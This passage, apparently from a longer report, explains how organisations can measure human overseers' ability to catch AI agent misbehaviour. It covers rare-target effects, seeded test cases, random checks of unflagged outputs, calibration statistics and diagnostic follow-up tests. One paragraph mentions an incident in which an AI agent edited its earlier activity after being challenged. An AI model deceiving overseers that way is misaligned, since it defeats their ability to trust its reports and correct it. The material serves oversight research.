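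A larger body of evidence also suggests that rarity mainly affects the criterion, the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, while sensitivity hardly differed. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower. Few of the experiments tested rates below 1%. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, used ratings from 1 to 6 instead of yes-or-no answers. Rarity again shifted the criterion and had a much smaller effect on discrimination.

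Some of this shift is sensible. People should flag less when targets are rare, because the same evidence implies a 60% chance of a target in one setting and a 5.7% chance in another. If a miss did the same harm relative to a false alarm in both mammography settings, the bell-curve model would justify raising the criterion by almost 3, but the radiologists raised it by 0.44. So a higher miss rate for rare misbehaviour doesn't prove that an overseer's threshold is wrong. Proving that requires comparing the threshold with the one the organisation wants.

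An organisation also cannot assume that its overseers have become more reluctant to flag. This shift towards reluctance was larger in experiments where people learned the answer after every case, which overseers seldom do. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people applied a label more freely as true examples of it became rarer.

Overseers may miss some misbehaviour because they approve it by accident. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their answers. A test of overseers should let them withdraw an approval, and should count only the final decision.

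### What seeded cases leave out

Airports already seed test cases on a large scale. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take remedial training. Airports assign this training without first finding out why a screener's detection rate is low, which might be because she has been told to keep the queue moving.

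In their own experiments, people searched for letters among similar shapes. Adding 50 seeded targets to 250 ordinary trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, and people then found more of the ordinary targets too. A heavily seeded test can therefore make overseers look better than they usually are. The mammography study avoided most of this problem by adding seeded cases slowly, but this took nine months.

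The benefit was also limited to the kind of target that was seeded. When people looked for two letters and the researchers seeded only one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter seeded most often. If a company seeds only backdoors in login code, its reviewers may learn to look only there, and their catch rate on seeded cases won't measure well how they perform on the rest of their work.

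Mistakes that are easy to plant may also be easier to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had made the seven that they all missed by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The test involved no human reviewers, but it suggests that seeded cases should include missing warnings and deleted checks as well as false statements. It is unknown how planted errors compare with the errors in real papers.

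Covering more kinds of misbehaviour takes more cases. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 students caught an average of 54% of 12 errors planted in AI-assisted writing. The researchers treated the comparison between error types as exploratory because there were only four errors of each type. If a company divides 100 seeded cases equally among five types, it has 20 of each, and each catch rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

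Deliberate deception is the hardest kind of misbehaviour to imitate. The agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it, whereas a planted backdoor does not change in response to questions. A company could make the test more realistic by instructing another AI agent to hide a flaw and respond to questions about it, but the test would still cover only the tricks that agent tried. A low catch rate on seeded cases is a warning whatever form real misbehaviour takes, but a high one is evidence only about misbehaviour that resembles those cases.

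### Outputs that nobody checked

Many organisations investigate only the outputs that someone has flagged. This would produce no data for Ana, Ben and Chloe, who flagged nothing.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and an overseer flags 300 outputs, of which 50 are bad. If the company checks only those 300, it finds only the bad outputs she caught, so her catch rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 50%. The company also learns nothing about her calibration at low probabilities, where all her misses are. Its estimate of her calibration may also be wrong at middle probabilities, where she flags some outputs and passes others. If she flags the ones that give her an extra reason for doubt, they will be bad more often than the unchecked outputs to which she assigned the same probability.

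The company therefore has to check a random sample of the outputs she passed. A sample of 500 from the 9,700 would contain two or three bad ones on average, and each would represent about 19 in the whole set. Finding one would suggest a catch rate of 72%, and finding five would suggest 34%. Either could easily happen, so random checks need to be large or continue for a long time. They are still worth doing alongside seeding, because only they can find real misses of a kind nobody thought to plant.

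Checking more of the outputs that she found slightly suspicious makes better use of the same effort. The company then has to weight each checked output by the number of outputs it represents. Merkle and Hartman derived a weighted version of Murphy's split for tournaments in which questions stayed open for different lengths of time, and the same formula works here. The company can also use it to give seeded cases less weight, so that they don't distort the base rate.

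Reviewing unflagged cases can also limit the effect of errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 if reviewers relied on the flags alone, but only from 27 to 25 if they also reviewed other cases.

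### Binning and chance

When overseers can state any probability, few outputs get the same one, so analysts usually sort the judgements into bins before computing the components. The choice of bins can change the diagnosis. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and found that one forecasting method's reliability diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

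Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data, so two analysts with the same data will always get the same answer. It assumes that a higher stated probability never means a lower true risk. Suppose 1 of 100 outputs marked 1% is bad, 6 of 100 marked 5%, 4 of 100 marked 10%, and 12 of 40 marked 40%. The frequencies are 1%, 6%, 4% and 30%. The drop from 6% to 4% conflicts with the assumption, so the procedure merges those two groups, which gives 10 bad outputs in 200, or 5%. The recalibrated values are then 1%, 5%, 5% and 30%.

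One of the Niamey forecasts, from a leading European weather model, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Its calibration error was 0.066 and its discrimination 0.044. A statistically adjusted version of the same forecast scored better, at 0.232, but its discrimination was only 0.030. The original would have scored 0.200 after recalibration, and the adjusted version 0.214. Both recalibrated scores are optimistic, because the recalibration was fitted to the same 86 days it was tested on.

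Random patterns can only raise isotonic regression's measure of discrimination, because that measure can't be negative. Ordinary binning has a similar bias. An overseer who assigned 11 different probabilities at random to 200 outputs would, on average, appear to have a resolution of 5% of the uncertainty. A simple check is to shuffle an overseer's answers among the outputs many times and see how often the shuffled data give a resolution as high as the original.

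Estimates of calibration error are biased upwards too. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) simulated sets of 250 forecasts whose true calibration error and resolution were known. The usual formulas overestimated both by about 0.003 on average. A correction by Ferro and Fricker removed most of that bias, but the resolution estimates still typically varied by about 0.008 from one set to the next, around a true value of 0.029.

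He also derived formulas for the margins of error and applied them to ten years of daily temperature forecasts. Even with more than 3,000 forecasts, resolution was 0.054 ± 0.007. The bias correction cut calibration error by more than half, to 0.0004, and the margin of error around that figure included zero. At a base rate of 1%, the estimate of Reviewer A's resolution would be much less precise relative to its size. With 1,000 outputs, it would be about 0.0010, with a standard error of 0.0006.

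These margins assume the cases are independent. Twenty code changes from one agent session may all contain the same mistake, and would then provide little more information than one change. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same assumption when they draw bands showing how far a well-calibrated forecaster's diagram could deviate by chance.

Small numbers also limit step 4. Half of a 1,000-output sample contains about five bad outputs, too few to fit a separate correction at each level of suspicion. Those data can support little more than shifting all the log-odds up or down by the same amount. Pooling judgements from several overseers gives more data, but it can hide that one overseer is too trusting and another too suspicious.

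### From the result to the next test

A result usually leaves several causes open, so it should lead to another test before anyone orders a course or a new screen.

| Result | What it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The margins of error are too wide to tell | Everything | Add seeded cases or continue for longer |
| Calibration error is high | Wrong beliefs, or a test with an unfamiliar base rate | Correct for the base rate, then test a recalibration on the held-out cases |
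| Recalibration fails on held-out cases | Too little data, or different errors in different kinds of work | Collect more cases and examine each kind of work separately |
| Recalibrated probabilities are good, but misses are common | A wrong threshold, or fear of the consequences of flagging | State the threshold as a number and see whether the flags change |
| Resolution is low | Missing information, lack of knowledge, or inconsistency | Show the relevant facts directly, and repeat some old outputs |
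| Seeded cases are caught, but random checks find misses | Seeds unlike real misbehaviour, or too many seeds | Model new seeds on the misses and plant them more slowly |

To find out whether misses come from the overseers or from the display, the organisation can show the same overseers similar outputs, randomly assigning each output to the usual screen or to a version that adds the relevant facts without a verdict. As in the comparison suggested for the lens model, a higher d-prime with the added facts means the overseers could use them but weren't getting them from the usual screen.

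The comparison needs many seeded cases. With 100 bad outputs in each form, the difference between two catch rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take almost 400 bad outputs in each form.

If d-prime doesn't rise, the display may still be at fault, because the new version may have added the wrong facts. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An organisation that only asked whether people liked the new interface might have judged it a success.

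Records of what overseers do can show whether those who missed misbehaviour never ran the check that would have revealed it, or ran it and misread the result. The miss rate would be the same in both cases. *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, combined the results of each task with interaction logs and eye tracking.

An expert can help with the remaining cases. If she does much better than the usual overseers on the same screen, the screen contains the necessary information, and they either don't know how to use it or use it inconsistently. Having them judge old outputs again will show which. If she does badly with that screen but well with the agent's full logs, the display leaves out something she needs. If she fails even with the logs, the organisation probably has to record more about the agent's work before either training or a new display can help.
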